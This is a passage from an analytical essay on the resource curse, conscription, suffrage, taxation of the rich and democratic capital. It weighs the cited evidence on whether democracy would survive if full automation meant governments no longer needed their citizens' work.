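Wiens, Poast and Clark (2014), in *The Political Resource Curse*, tested the two claims separately, using data on 166 countries between 1816 and 2006. They estimated how resource income, as a share of GDP, affects the probability that a country will be a democracy the following year. If the share rises from 5 to 10 per cent in an autocracy, that probability falls by about a quarter, for example from 5 per cent to 3.8 per cent. In democracies, they found only very small effects that could easily be due to chance.

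They expected this difference because an autocrat can spend new oil money before anyone has the power to object. In an established democracy, voters, courts and newspapers are already watching the budget when the money arrives, and they can stop the government from using it to entrench itself.

Two other studies reached the same conclusion using different methods. Tsui found that oil discoveries had essentially no political effect in democracies. Caselli and Tesei studied 131 countries between 1962 and 2009, using changes in the world price of each country's main export commodity, which few governments can influence. Higher prices did not make democracies less democratic, but they made autocracies harsher, mainly those that still allowed some political competition.

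In Kazakhstan, for example, a 2002 law tightened the rules for political parties after the oil price had doubled in three years, and the number of legal parties fell from 19 to 8. Most measured effects are much smaller. If the price rises by 20 per cent a year for three years, a typical autocracy's democracy score falls by less than a tenth of a point in the following year, on a scale from −10 to 10.

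Smith and Waldner suggest that oil may have helped some new democracies survive as democracy spread worldwide in recent decades. Governments can use oil money to pay for things voters want without raising anyone's taxes. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, this would give the rich less reason to support a coup.

The finding by Wiens and colleagues is the most reassuring evidence in the oil research, but it does not cover the situation full automation would create. They class a country as highly dependent if resources provide at least a quarter of its GDP on average. Every country in that group is an autocracy, so their data include no democracy whose government could nearly do without its people's work. Democracies also broke down only 72 times in the data, which makes a moderate effect hard to detect.

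The studies also measure institutions, such as competitive elections and limits on the executive, so they cannot show whether people or their leaders became less attached to democracy.

### Norway, Venezuela and Kuwait

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that oil did not harm. It had been democratic for about 70 years when companies found oil in the North Sea, and Tsui dates the peak of its discoveries to 1979. Nearly half a century later, it is still one of the world's most secure democracies. The government puts much of its oil income into a public fund and spends only a small part of the fund each year.

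Norway is a democracy with a large oil income, but its government never stopped needing its people. Oil provides roughly 30 per cent of government revenue, compared with about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, so most of the budget still comes from the rest of the economy. Extracting oil from under the North Sea is also technically difficult and takes skilled workers. Norway is good evidence that a democracy can control a large oil income, but not that it can survive when the government has no other income.

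Venezuela became a democracy in 1958, when it was already a major oil exporter. For about forty years, parties competed in elections and handed over power peacefully, while many of its neighbours had military governments. Smith and Waldner cite Terry Lynn Karl's argument that Venezuelan democracy was stable because of oil, which let the parties share out money instead of fighting over taxes.

That arrangement depended on the oil price. After prices fell in the 1980s, incomes declined and the government cut subsidies. Deadly riots followed in 1989, and army officers attempted two coups in 1992. One of their leaders, Hugo Chávez, won the presidency in 1998. He and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, took control of the courts, the electoral authority and the state oil company, and elections gradually stopped being fair. When the oil company's staff went on strike in 2002 to force Chávez out, he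 dismissed thousands of them and stayed in power. Higher oil prices then paid for popular social programmes.

Venezuelan democracy therefore weakened when oil rents fell, and the government became more authoritarian as rents recovered. This is hard to explain by the government's not needing taxpayers, because it had needed them about as little in the peaceful decades. It fits better with Karl's account, in which the parties' support depended on having money to distribute. Venezuela also shows that democratic institutions can last more than a generation on rent and then collapse within about ten years.

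Kuwait is closer to what Drago and Laine describe. Before oil, its ruling family relied on merchants for revenue and had to listen to them. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the government less accountable to the merchants. Kuwaiti citizens now pay no income tax, receive free schooling and health care, and mostly work for the state. Foreigners do most of the other work and cannot vote, although the economy depends on them.

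Kuwait nevertheless had an elected parliament from 1963 that could question ministers and block laws. Kuwait's rulers suspended it from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992, and it came back each time. In May 2024 the Emir, Sheikh Mishal Al-Ahmad Al-Sabah, dissolved it again and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

Kuwait's parliament had not returned by September 2026, when the Gulf Centre for Human Rights reported in *Kuwait* (2026) that the country's highest court had sentenced many former members of parliament to prison. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Kuwait Court Orders Imprisonment of Former MPs, Including Musallam Al-Barrak* (2026) reports that the court overturned the acquittals of 15 people, most of them former members, on charges that included contesting the Emir's authority.

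The government has also reduced the number of people with political rights. In August 2026 a decree took away naturalised citizens' right to vote or stand for election (Arab Times, *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run*, 2026). A separate campaign to revoke citizenship has affected thousands of people, according to Euronews' Arabic report on the new citizenship law, *الكويت تشدد قانون الجنسية* (2026). A state that lives on taxes loses revenue when it strips people of citizenship. Whatever its motives, Kuwait's government loses almost none because its income comes from other sources, and it then has fewer people to support.

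Kuwait's parliament functioned, with interruptions, for six decades in a state that hardly needed its citizens' taxes. Generous benefits did not prevent its closure in 2024, and Kuwaitis who lost their vote could not threaten to withhold taxes because they did not pay them. The closure is weak evidence about what would happen in an established democracy, since Kuwait's citizens were never powerful enough to make their parliament secure.

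Rulers of oil states differ greatly in how much of the income they share. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource rents per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a serious threat of revolt. If they are right, the welfare of people in the Gulf depends on a threat that automated police and soldiers could remove.

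### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Oil states still need some workers and soldiers, who can bring a government down. The Shah of Iran had enormous oil revenues and spent much of them on his army. In late 1978 oil workers went on strike and stopped most exports, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. Ross found that oil income is associated with higher military spending but not with more soldiers, so money had already replaced some people, and full automation would let rulers replace the remaining workers and soldiers.

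Oil has value only because other countries buy it, and their economies still run on human work. Oil states depend on those countries for weapons, machinery and sometimes protection. Kuwait's parliament returned in 1992, after a coalition led by the United States had driven out an Iraqi invasion. That rescue gave the ruling family a reason to care how it looked abroad. Citizens of an oil state can also look for work in other countries. Automating most large economies would weaken both of these limits on rulers.

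Oil and AI also differ in who owns them, which could help or harm democracy. Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to protect autocrats only when governments took the profits from foreign companies. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, so a government would have to tax them or take them over. Wiens and colleagues argue that rulers accept limits on their power when they need revenue from people who can move their assets elsewhere. A government that taxed a few AI companies might therefore have to share power, but only with the companies' owners.

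Oil runs out, and its price can collapse. A ruler who expects this has a reason to educate people and build other industries, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do with its Vision 2030 plan. But AI could become cheaper and more useful every year as technology improves, so a government that lived on income from AI would have much less reason to prepare for a time when it needed its people again.

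## The end of mass armies, the vote and taxes on the rich

Rich democracies have already lost one reason to need most of their people. For about a century, a great power needed millions of men in its armed forces to win a major war. It now needs far fewer, and most rich democracies ended conscription between 1960 and 2011. If governments widened the vote and taxed the rich to repay citizens for military service, both concessions should have become less secure since then. Governments have kept the wider vote but cut the very high taxes on the rich.

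### Why armies grew and then shrank

Before railways, armies took most of their food from the land they marched through, so an army of a million would soon have starved. Napoleon had about 62,000 men at Austerlitz in 1805. Trains could bring men, food and ammunition from the other end of a country, and the telegraph let generals command much larger forces. France was the first to make significant use of railways in a war, in Italy in 1859.

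*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) collects figures for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. The table gives averages for the years when these countries were at war.

| Century | Size of armed forces | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

The highest share in the twentieth century was 16 per cent. Onorato and colleagues find a large jump in army size after 1859 but no general one after 1789. Many scholars, by contrast, trace mass armies to the French Revolution and its idea that every citizen should defend the nation.

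From about 1970, cruise missiles and laser-guided bombs could hit distant targets precisely, which made mass armies less necessary and easier to destroy. By the late 1970s this worried Soviet planners, who intended to send a mass army quickly west across Europe. The share of the population in uniform was about 2 percentage points lower in great powers at war after 1970 than in those at war between 1859 and 1969. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on railways, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and nuclear weapons may also have made mass armies less useful.

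Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973. The Local (2025) gives 1994 for Belgium, 1997 for the Netherlands, 2001 for Spain and 2005 for Italy. Sweden followed in 2010 and Germany in 2011, according to DW's *As Germany mulls military service return, what about Europe?* Lists differ by a few years because governments often announce the end of conscription long before the last conscripts finish their service. France, for example, abolished it in 1997 but took in its last conscripts in 2001, according to CPTI, a group that campaigns for conscientious objectors.

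### Did military service win the vote?

The timing of some reforms suggests that the need for soldiers helped extend the vote. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave all men the vote in 1918. In 1917, when Canada needed conscripts and the draft was unpopular, it gave the vote to everyone serving in its forces, including nurses and soldiers under 21. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after a campaign with the slogan "old enough to fight, old enough to vote".

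Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested the idea on countries where some men could not yet vote. Their data begin in 1817 and include 47 extensions of the vote to men of new social classes. A country with conscription had an 11.9 per cent chance of extending the vote in a year of war, and a 2.3 per cent chance in a year of peace. Without conscription, the chance was about 1.5 per cent a year in war or peace. Over four years, these rates give a country with conscription a 40 per cent chance of extending the vote if it is at war, and a 9 per cent chance if it is at peace.

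Governments may have extended the vote to repay soldiers or because they feared them. Soldiers are most dangerous to a government when they come home armed, so fear should have produced wider democratic reforms just after wars, but Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and such reforms. If governments were repaying conscripts, nearly all of whom were men, conscription should not have made votes for women more likely, and it did not. Both results favour repayment, though 47 extensions of the vote are a small sample.

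Other researchers give more weight to fear of revolution. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, found that a revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe raised the odds of a major suffrage reform in the same year by 75 per cent. In their broadest comparison, of up to 21 countries, war raised the chance of reform by 1.4 percentage points a year, but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could be zero. They did not separate wars fought by conscripts from other wars, so they could have missed the effect that Ingesson and colleagues found. Przeworski, in *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), used worldwide data and also concluded that poorer men got the vote because they threatened revolution. The British reform fits either explanation, since parliament passed it three months after the Bolsheviks took power in Russia.

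War may also have helped women win the vote, but less directly. Hicks (2013), in *War and the political zeitgeist*, found that countries that fought foreign wars in the twentieth century were more than twice as likely to give women the vote afterwards. In Britain, voters had to have lived continuously at one address, so men who moved into barracks had lost the vote. According to The Conversation, a Conservative politician's demand for a "soldiers vote" opened the debate that also led to votes for women. Teele, in *Women & the Vote*, argues instead that in the largest group of countries, where women got the vote some time after men, politicians supported reform when they faced strong competition and expected women to vote for their party.

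The Netherlands stayed neutral in the First World War and still gave all men the vote in 1917 and women in 1919. Military service probably led some countries to extend the vote sooner, but it was not the only reason anywhere. Some of the other reasons may still apply, so the vote's survival after conscription ended is weaker evidence that a norm can outlast its cause.

### The conscription of wealth

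The link between mass armies and taxes on the rich is stronger. *Why Might Governments Tax the Rich?* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2016) compiles the top rates of income and inheritance tax in twenty countries from 1800 to 2013. Scheve told Stanford News (*Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*) that no country's top income tax rate exceeded 10 per cent before 1914. According to the pair's figures, quoted by Michigan Radio, the top rate rose over the war years from 7 to 77 per cent in the United States, and from 2 per cent in 1915 to 50 per cent in 1919 in France.

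In *Taxing the Rich* (2015), a presentation of the same research, Scheve and Stasavage estimate that mobilising a mass army raised a country's top income tax rate by 15 to 17 percentage points relative to countries that did not mobilise. Giving all men the vote made no clear difference. Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion in a separate study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). The finding on the vote fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which poor voters tax the rich once they can, although top tax rates are only one part of redistribution.

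In Scheve and Stasavage's explanation, mass war gave supporters of high taxes a new argument. The state forced men to fight but did not take anyone's capital, and factory owners profited from war orders. Britain's Labour Party therefore called for a "conscription of wealth". Canada's finance minister was still rejecting an income tax in April 1917, but the government announced conscription in May and introduced an income tax bill in July.

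The table gives their figures for total taxes in Britain as a percentage of income, which come from a study published in 1943.

| Yearly income | 1913 | 1918 | 1937 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 5.4 | 9.9 | 10.4 | 19.1 |
| £500 | 4.4 | 10.2 | 5.6 | 18.4 |
| £10,000 | 8.0 | 42.5 | 39.1 | 68.3 |
| £50,000 | 8.4 | 50.6 | 56.7 | 90.7 |

Taxes on the rich were still about as high in 1937 as in 1918, when the war ended. Britain was still paying its war debts, and politicians were still arguing over who should pay them.

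The Cato Institute's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's book, accepts that mass war and high taxes coincided but finds the evidence about fairness weak. Governments at war also simply needed money. Scheve and Stasavage reply that the countries most desperate for money were not the ones that taxed the rich. They also classified the arguments in British parliamentary speeches on income tax between 1909 and 1918 to see whether appeals to wartime sacrifice became more common.

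Wartime sacrifice did not raise taxes on the rich everywhere. Haffert (2019), in *War mobilization or war destruction?*, found that these taxes rose much less in countries where the war had destroyed a lot of capital, because governments wanted owners to rebuild it. Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, concluded that mass war raised them only where elites lacked the resources to stop it. So even when governments needed millions of soldiers, owners could limit what those soldiers got in return.

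### How fast the taxes fell

The top American income tax rate was 94 per cent in 1945, 70 per cent when the draft ended in 1973, and 28 per cent in 1988. If it would have stayed at 7 per cent without the wars, about three-quarters of the increase had been reversed by 1988, a half-life of 21 years. But the rate later rose again and is now 37 per cent, so the half-life measured from 1945 to 2026 is 53 years. Peacetime politics probably favours a rate well above 7 per cent, in which case the wartime part of the increase disappeared quickly and the rest may be permanent.

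Scheve and Stasavage think high taxes on the rich were bound to fall once people stopped talking about wartime sacrifice. Supporters could then argue only that the rich could afford to pay, which had never persuaded enough voters. This would also explain why the United States could cut these taxes during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, which it fought with volunteers.

Their theory does not explain when the cuts came, as they acknowledge, and neither does the end of conscription. Sweden abolished its inheritance tax in 2004, six years before it suspended military service, and Canada abolished its own in 1971, about 25 years after its last conscripts came home. They argue that what mattered was the memory of a mass war. That memory could fade at almost any speed, so the theory is hard to test against the dates.

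The most obvious rival explanation is that owners forced governments to cut taxes by threatening to move their money abroad. If so, top rates should have been lower in countries that let money leave freely. Scheve and Stasavage find no such pattern for personal income tax, but they note that researchers commonly find one for company taxes. Company taxes matter more here, because under full automation most income would probably reach its owners through companies.

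Lobbying by the rich cannot be the whole explanation for the fall in taxes on them, since inheritance tax also disappeared in Canada and Sweden, where private money plays a smaller part in politics than in the United States. Governments also did not generally cut top rates in response to slower growth. A change in economic beliefs that spread between countries could still be part of the explanation, but Scheve and Stasavage point out that opponents had argued since the sixteenth century that these taxes were bad for investment.

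### Why the vote lasted longer

No country that ended conscription on the dates above has since taken the vote away from a social class or from women, although some American states have made voting harder. Americans aged 18 to 20 have kept the vote in the 53 years since the government last drafted anyone.

Britain, the United States, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden have together spent about 277 years without conscription. If each had run a 1.1 per cent risk per year of losing universal suffrage, there would be only a 5 per cent chance that all nine would have kept it, as they have. The true risk is probably lower, which would put the half-life of universal suffrage without conscription at more than 60 years. The calculation treats the nine countries as independent, although they trade with one another and most are military allies.

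Voters can defend their right to vote at the ballot box. Suppose a government held a referendum on taking the vote from the poorest 40 per cent of citizens. If all of them voted against, the proposal would need the support of more than five-sixths of everyone else. A tax cut for the richest 1 per cent takes nothing visible from most voters, so it needs much less support.

This defence works only while governments count the votes and obey the result. White Southerners used violence and fraud against Black voters before they changed the law. Italy conscripted men throughout Mussolini's dictatorship, so the government's need for soldiers did not protect elections there.

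The vote and high taxes on the rich were also justified by different ideas. Most people came to believe that every citizen should have the vote, whether or not they had served. High taxes on the rich were meant to compensate for an unequal burden, so that reason for them ended when the burden did. Opponents of these taxes even appealed to political equality, arguing that if each person has one vote, each should pay the same rate of tax. The fall in top rates is therefore not good evidence that liberal norms were weakening.

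### The partial return of military service

Russia's war against Ukraine has made European governments want more soldiers again. Sweden had already restored conscription in 2017, after Russia annexed Crimea. European Newsroom lists nine EU members with conscription and reports that Croatia planned to start two months of compulsory training in January 2026. Germany chose a voluntary scheme that it can make compulsory if too few people join, according to SlashGear's *These European Countries Still Have Mandatory Military Service*.

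The new voluntary schemes are tiny compared with the mobilisations of the world wars. The Local reports that France hopes for 3,000 volunteers in the first year and 10,000 by 2030, about 0.015 per cent of its population, and that Belgium hopes for 1,000 by 2028. Londoño Vélez counts a war as one of mass mobilisation only if more than 2 per cent of the population serves, which in France would be almost 1.4 million people.

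Schemes this small are unlikely to revive calls for the conscription of wealth, but they show that precision weapons have made mass armies rare but not obsolete. A government that may one day need its young people to fight still has some reason to keep their loyalty. Armies of machines could remove that reason.

### What governments still needed

Governments that no longer needed mass armies still needed workers and taxpayers. Tax revenue in the countries that Scheve and Stasavage studied averaged 9 per cent of GDP in 1900, 20 per cent in 1950 and 43 per cent by the end of the century. Before 1945 these governments spent little on anything except wars and basic public services. Much of the later growth went on pensions, health care and other social programmes, while armies were shrinking.

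Leicht counts this growth as evidence against a strict theory of leverage, but voters still had leverage as workers. They must also have paid for most of the increase themselves, through taxes on ordinary wages and spending, because revenue more than doubled after 1950 while top tax rates on the rich fell.

Welfare states grew mainly by moving money among workers, or from people's working years to their old age. Full automation would end most wages. Governments would then have to fund welfare by taxing the owners of the machines, and in peacetime voters have seldom taxed the rich that heavily for long.

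## Village councils, experience of democracy and support for it today

Most of the cases so far are about other norms, or institutions such as the vote, but economists have also studied belief in democracy itself. Some ask whether peoples whose villages once chose their own leaders have more democratic governments today. Others ask whether people come to support democracy by living under it.

### Villages that chose their own leaders

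The *Ethnographic Atlas* also records how villages and clans got their headmen. In most societies an heir took over, but in some the community chose the headman by election or informal agreement. In *The Transmission of Democracy*, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) used the plough study's method of matching by language to calculate the share of each country's population whose ancestors chose their headmen. The share averages 59 per cent in Europe and 18 per cent in Africa, though it is above 90 per cent in Somalia, Morocco, Egypt and Tunisia.

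They compared these shares with the Polity score, which rates national governments from −10 (hereditary monarchy) to 10 (consolidated democracy). They adjusted for European descent, farmland and the date of the records. The table gives the difference in score between a country where everyone's ancestors chose their headman and one where nobody's did.

| Period | Number of countries | Difference in Polity score |
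|---|---|---|
| 1850–1899 | 46 | 3.6 |
| 1900–1949 | 73 | 3.0 |
| 1950–1999 | 148 | 2.0 |

The fall from 3.6 to 2.0 in a century may not be real, because each estimate has a margin of error of 2.5 to 3 points and the later periods include many new states. If it is real, it implies a half-life of about 120 years.

The differences in attitudes are small. In the World Values Survey, people in countries with a full tradition of choosing headmen scored 0.15 points higher on a four-point scale of agreement that democracy is better than any other form of government, and 0.44 points higher on a ten-point scale of how important it is to live in a democracy. The averages were 3.2 and 8.5, so most people supported democracy regardless of their ancestors' traditions. Giuliano and Nunn gave everyone in a country the same ancestry score, so the 112,534 answers to the first question provide only 68 separate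 cases.

The measure also misses some forms of local democracy. Botswana scores zero, yet Tswana chiefs traditionally consulted a public assembly, the *kgotla*, and the country has held competitive elections since independence in 1966. Egypt has one of the highest scores but has had autocratic governments for most of its modern history.

### Where the tradition was lost

In *Power and Persistence*, Bentzen, Hariri and Robinson (2017) used the same kind of records for 854 societies, but assigned each society to the present-day country where it had lived. Countries where every society had chosen its leaders scored 4.1 points higher on the Polity scale between 1990 and 2010 than countries where none had. When they compared only countries in the same region, the difference fell to between 1.5 and 2 points and could easily be due to chance. As in the plough study, other things that neighbouring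 countries share may explain much of the simple correlation.

The link is stronger for groups that were powerful. The difference within a region is 4.7 points among societies with communities of at least 1,000 people, but only 0.8 among those with smaller communities, too small to distinguish from zero. The contrast is similar between societies within 400 kilometres of the modern capital and those further away. Bentzen and colleagues chose these cut-offs because they fitted the data best, which tends to exaggerate a result, but most of the other cut-offs they tried gave similar results.

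The paper's examples are Ghana and Uganda. The Ashanti, the dominant people in precolonial Ghana, chose their ruler, and an assembly could remove him. After unrest in 1948, a commission on reform recommended building a modern democracy on such traditions, and the 1951 constitution created an elected legislature. Buganda, the strongest kingdom in Uganda, was a hereditary monarchy. It boycotted the 1958 and 1961 elections because it feared that a democratic central government would weaken its king. But Ghana is an awkward example because its first democracy soon gave way to one-party rule and coups, and a lasting one began only in 1992.

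The tradition disappeared where outsiders took power. In colonies that Europeans settled in large numbers, the customs of even the powerful local societies have almost no link with democracy today. The Comanche and the Navajo chose their leaders, but the settlers who founded the United States ignored their institutions. Elsewhere outside Europe, the link is weaker where colonial rule lasted longer, by roughly 2 points per century on the measure based on distance from the capital.

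Bentzen and colleagues conclude that institutions are "frozen power relations", which last while the groups behind them stay strong. If they are right, a long tradition of self-government gives little protection to people who have lost their leverage. Their results also don't support a half-life of 120 years, because among societies with large communities, the link between traditional self-government and national democracy was stronger after 1950 than before.

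Even where a link exists, it may not be because parents passed democratic values on to their children. Reformers can revive a tradition, or partly invent one, when they need it. Swedes, Danes and Norwegians, for example, began to talk about an ancient Scandinavian democracy in the 1930s to counter communism and fascism. The political scientist Adam Przeworski doubts that old customs matter much, and points out that English constitutional monarchy influenced modern Greek politics more than ancient Athens did.

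### Democracy as a stock that wears away

A country's own record of national democracy may matter more than its villages. Persson and Tabellini (2006), in *Democratic Capital*, treat this record as a stock that grows in years of democracy and wears away in years without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stock in year *t* is

*z*(*t*) = *δz*(*t*−1) + (1 − *δ*)*D*(*t*)

Here *D*(*t*) is 1 if the country is a democracy in year *t* and 0 otherwise, and *δ* is the fraction of the old stock that survives each year. Once democracy ends, the stock shrinks as in the decay equation, with *δ* as a yearly transmission rate.

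Persson and Tabellini had data on about 150 countries over up to 150 years. They tried many values of *δ* and kept the one that best predicted when countries became democracies or stopped being them. That value depends on how they defined democracy and which other factors they accounted for.

| Version | *δ* | Half-life | Stock after 25 years of democracy, starting from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad definition, few adjustments | 0.94 | 11 years | 79% |
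| Narrow definition, more adjustments | 0.97 | 23 years | 53% |
| Broad definition, more adjustments | 0.99 | 69 years | 22% |

Sweden, which the paper counts as a democracy from 1910, had almost a full stock by 2000 if *δ* is 0.94, but was still 40 per cent short if *δ* is 0.99. The paper gives no margin of error for *δ*, and the half-lives in the table differ by a factor of six.

These half-lives also measure how fast the stock declines only once democracy has ended, not how long liberal norms would outlast the labour incentive. In the equation, a country's stock keeps growing as long as it remains a democracy, whether or not anyone needs its people's work.

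On average, a democracy in the data had a 2 to 3 per cent chance of ending in any given year. Going from no stock of democratic experience to a full one lowers that chance by almost 2 percentage points. At a risk of 3 per cent a year, half of all democracies fail within 23 years, compared with 69 years at 1 per cent.

Only the experience of democracy that a country has built up since it last became democratic seems to protect its democracy. Experience from before a dictatorship does not make the next democracy safer, although it does seem to help bring the dictatorship down.

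Old democracies may also be safer because the fragile ones have already failed. Suppose that 50 new democracies each have a 5 per cent risk of failing every year and another 50 each have a 0.5 per cent risk. The average risk starts at 2.75 per cent. After 50 years, about 4 of the fragile democracies and 39 of the sturdy ones are left, and the average risk has fallen to 0.9 per cent, although no country has become safer. Persson and Tabellini tested for such hidden differences and mostly found little sign of them. But when they compared each country only with itself, the effect of the domestic stock reversed. That test is hard to interpret because it leaves out every democracy that never failed.

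The effect of democracy in other countries was more robust. For each country, Persson and Tabellini measured how democratic the rest of the world was, giving nearby countries more weight. A rise in this measure like the one for European countries between 1970 and 2000 lowers a democracy's annual risk of failing by almost 2 percentage points, about as much as a full stock of domestic democratic experience. This fits the idea that a decline of democracy could spread between neighbours.

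### Years lived under democracy

Democratic capital is a count of years and may not reflect what people believe, which surveys measure more directly. *On the endogeneity of political preferences* (Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln, 2015) uses 380,000 survey answers from 104 countries between 1994 and 2013 to compare people interviewed in the same country and year who had lived under democracy for different lengths of time. Those who had lived under democracy longer supported it more. About 8.5 extra years had as large an effect as the difference between primary and secondary schooling.

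Acemoglu, Ajzenman and colleagues (2023), in *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support*, studied a similar question with surveys of around 560,000 people in 110 countries. They counted the years each person had lived under democracy since the age of six, then compared age groups within each country and people of the same age across countries. Their main index combines approval of a democratic system with opposition to army rule, government by experts, and a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections.

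The second study found a much smaller effect. Ten more years of democracy raise support by about 4 per cent of a standard deviation. People who finished secondary school score about 20 per cent of a standard deviation higher than those who didn't. Matching that gap would take 50 years of democracy, compared with 8.5 years in the earlier study. The two studies use different questions and compare different levels of schooling, which may explain part of the disagreement. By the lower estimate, a lifetime of democracy raises people's support for it only modestly.

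Acemoglu and colleagues also divided each person's years under democracy into successful and unsuccessful ones, judging success by economic growth, corruption, internal peace or spending on public services. Successful years account for almost all of the effect of experience on support for democracy, and unsuccessful ones add no clear support. The standard for growth is low, because a year counts as successful unless growth was in roughly the worst quarter of the sample.

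Latin America illustrates the pattern. Support for democracy rose in Argentina and Chile after their dictatorships ended, but more in Chile, which had faster growth and less corruption. In Venezuela, support fell as democracy collapsed.

Under full automation, citizens who saw rising incomes, peace and good public services might keep supporting democracy even after they had lost their leverage. If the owners of the machines kept most of the gains, or if the government cut services, younger people would have less reason to become attached to democracy.

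People seem to learn from what they live through themselves. In Acemoglu and colleagues' data, a country's democratic record before a person's birth has no clear effect on their support for democracy, and experience counts about as much in middle age as in youth. So the support that comes from experience would mostly disappear within a lifetime if each new generation had to acquire its own. But the method removes permanent differences between countries, so it would miss a belief in democracy that a whole nation had passed down for centuries.

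It is less clear whether people also get used to autocracy. In *Love for democracy takes time*, Goethe University Frankfurt's summary of her study with Schündeln, Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln says that people come to accept any political system the longer they live under it. Acemoglu and colleagues find no sign that autocracies win support by performing well. The effects of living under democracy and under autocracy are hard to separate because, among people of the same age, an extra year under one is a year less under the other. People with more experience of democracy may have learned to like it, or may have had less time to get used to autocracy. If Fuchs-Schündeln is right, people who lost their democracy would gradually stop missing it.

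### Are old, rich democracies safe?

Przeworski and his colleagues made the best-known estimate of how income affects the survival of democracies. Using data from 1950 to 1990, they calculated that a democracy could expect to last about 8 years in a country with a yearly income per person below $1,000 (in 1985 prices), 16 years between $1,000 and $2,000, 33 years between $2,000 and $4,000, and 100 years between $4,000 and $6,000. No democracy in their data had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was before its coup of 1976. Every Western European country today has an income far above that level.

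Persson and Tabellini also find that higher income protects democracies, even when they compare each country only with itself over time. Acemoglu and colleagues argue instead that the link between income and democracy disappears once researchers account for lasting differences between countries, and that the rise of authoritarian populists in rich countries has undermined the idea that wealth makes democracy safe.

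Part of this dispute is about what counts as a failure. Persson and Tabellini ask only whether a country is a democracy, whereas the earlier work that Acemoglu and colleagues rely on used the full Polity scale. Wealth could keep a democracy from collapsing without keeping it from getting worse.

Recent declines are mostly of the second kind. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) uses country ratings from more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. According to its executive summary, the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Countries in the category below, electoral democracy, still hold competitive elections but have weaker courts, legislatures or civil liberties. The summary lists 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, with 74 per cent of the world's people living in autocracies.

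The decline has reached countries that would be safe by Przeworski's figures. In its press release, the institute says that nearly a quarter of all countries are becoming less democratic, and that six of the ten new cases are in Europe and North America. WEXFO (2026), a forum on freedom of expression, lists Italy and the United Kingdom among them. It also says that freedom of expression declined in 44 countries in 2025, more than any other democratic right.

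Some of the headline figures make the decline look more general than it is. The report puts democracy for the average person in the world back at its 1978 level. That average is weighted by population, so changes in a few large countries can shift it substantially. The summary attributes the fall in Western Europe and North America mainly to the United States.

Critics also question how reliable expert ratings are. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little worldwide decline over the previous decade. They said experts might have become gloomier because of news about democracy in general. Researchers at V-Dem replied that such measures miss the subtler ways leaders weaken courts and the press, and that they had found little evidence of growing pessimism among their experts. This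 exchange predates the changes of 2025, so it does not settle how serious those are.

If V-Dem's assessment of the United States is right, civil liberties can decline rapidly even in a very rich country with more than a century of democratic experience, and while its economy still depends on human work. Losing the labour incentive is therefore not the only danger to liberal norms, and anyone measuring its effect in future will have to separate it from declines that were already under way.

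### When citizens support democracy but lose it

Public support for democracy can stay high while leaders dismantle it. Support is high almost everywhere, including in countries that have never had free elections. Persson and Tabellini find that people in autocracies value democracy more than people in democracies do, after controlling for income and past experience of democracy.

Franklin Roosevelt said in 1938 that democracy had disappeared in several great nations "not because the people of those nations disliked democracy", but because they were tired of unemployment and insecurity. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo later studied failed democracies in South America and in Europe between the world wars. She found that most ordinary people had not turned against democracy, and she put more of the blame on political elites.

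In a recent example, Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010 with about 53 per cent of the vote, after campaigning mostly on the economy and the previous government's failures. It then wrote a new constitution, redrew the electoral districts and gave its allies control of public broadcasting. Few of the people who had voted for a change of government had asked for a weaker democracy.

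Public support may still help protect democracy. Acemoglu and colleagues find that, after an economic shock, coups and political instability are less likely in democracies with more public support, though they describe this evidence as only suggestive. Support should matter more against a coup than against gradual change.

Persson and Tabellini's model helps explain why. In it, citizens decide whether to defend democracy against a coup, and their chance of success equals the share who take part. Those who take part bear a burden whether they win or lose, and benefit only if they win. Nobody knows exactly how large the burden will be or what others will do. In equilibrium, each person takes part only if they expect the burden to be less than half the benefit.

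Suppose each citizen gains 10 if democracy survives a coup and loses 6 by defending it. If everyone took part, the coup would fail and each would be better off by 4. But 6 is more than half of 10, so most people stay at home and the coup succeeds, although every citizen wanted it to fail.

The same reasoning shows how a leader can avoid resistance by moving slowly. If democracy is worth 10 to each citizen and the burden of protesting is 2, most people will protest against a coup that would take away all 10 at once, because 2 is less than half of 10. If the leader instead dismantles democracy in ten steps, each worth 1 to a citizen, people never have enough reason to protest, because 2 is more than half of 1.

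## How full automation would differ from the past cases

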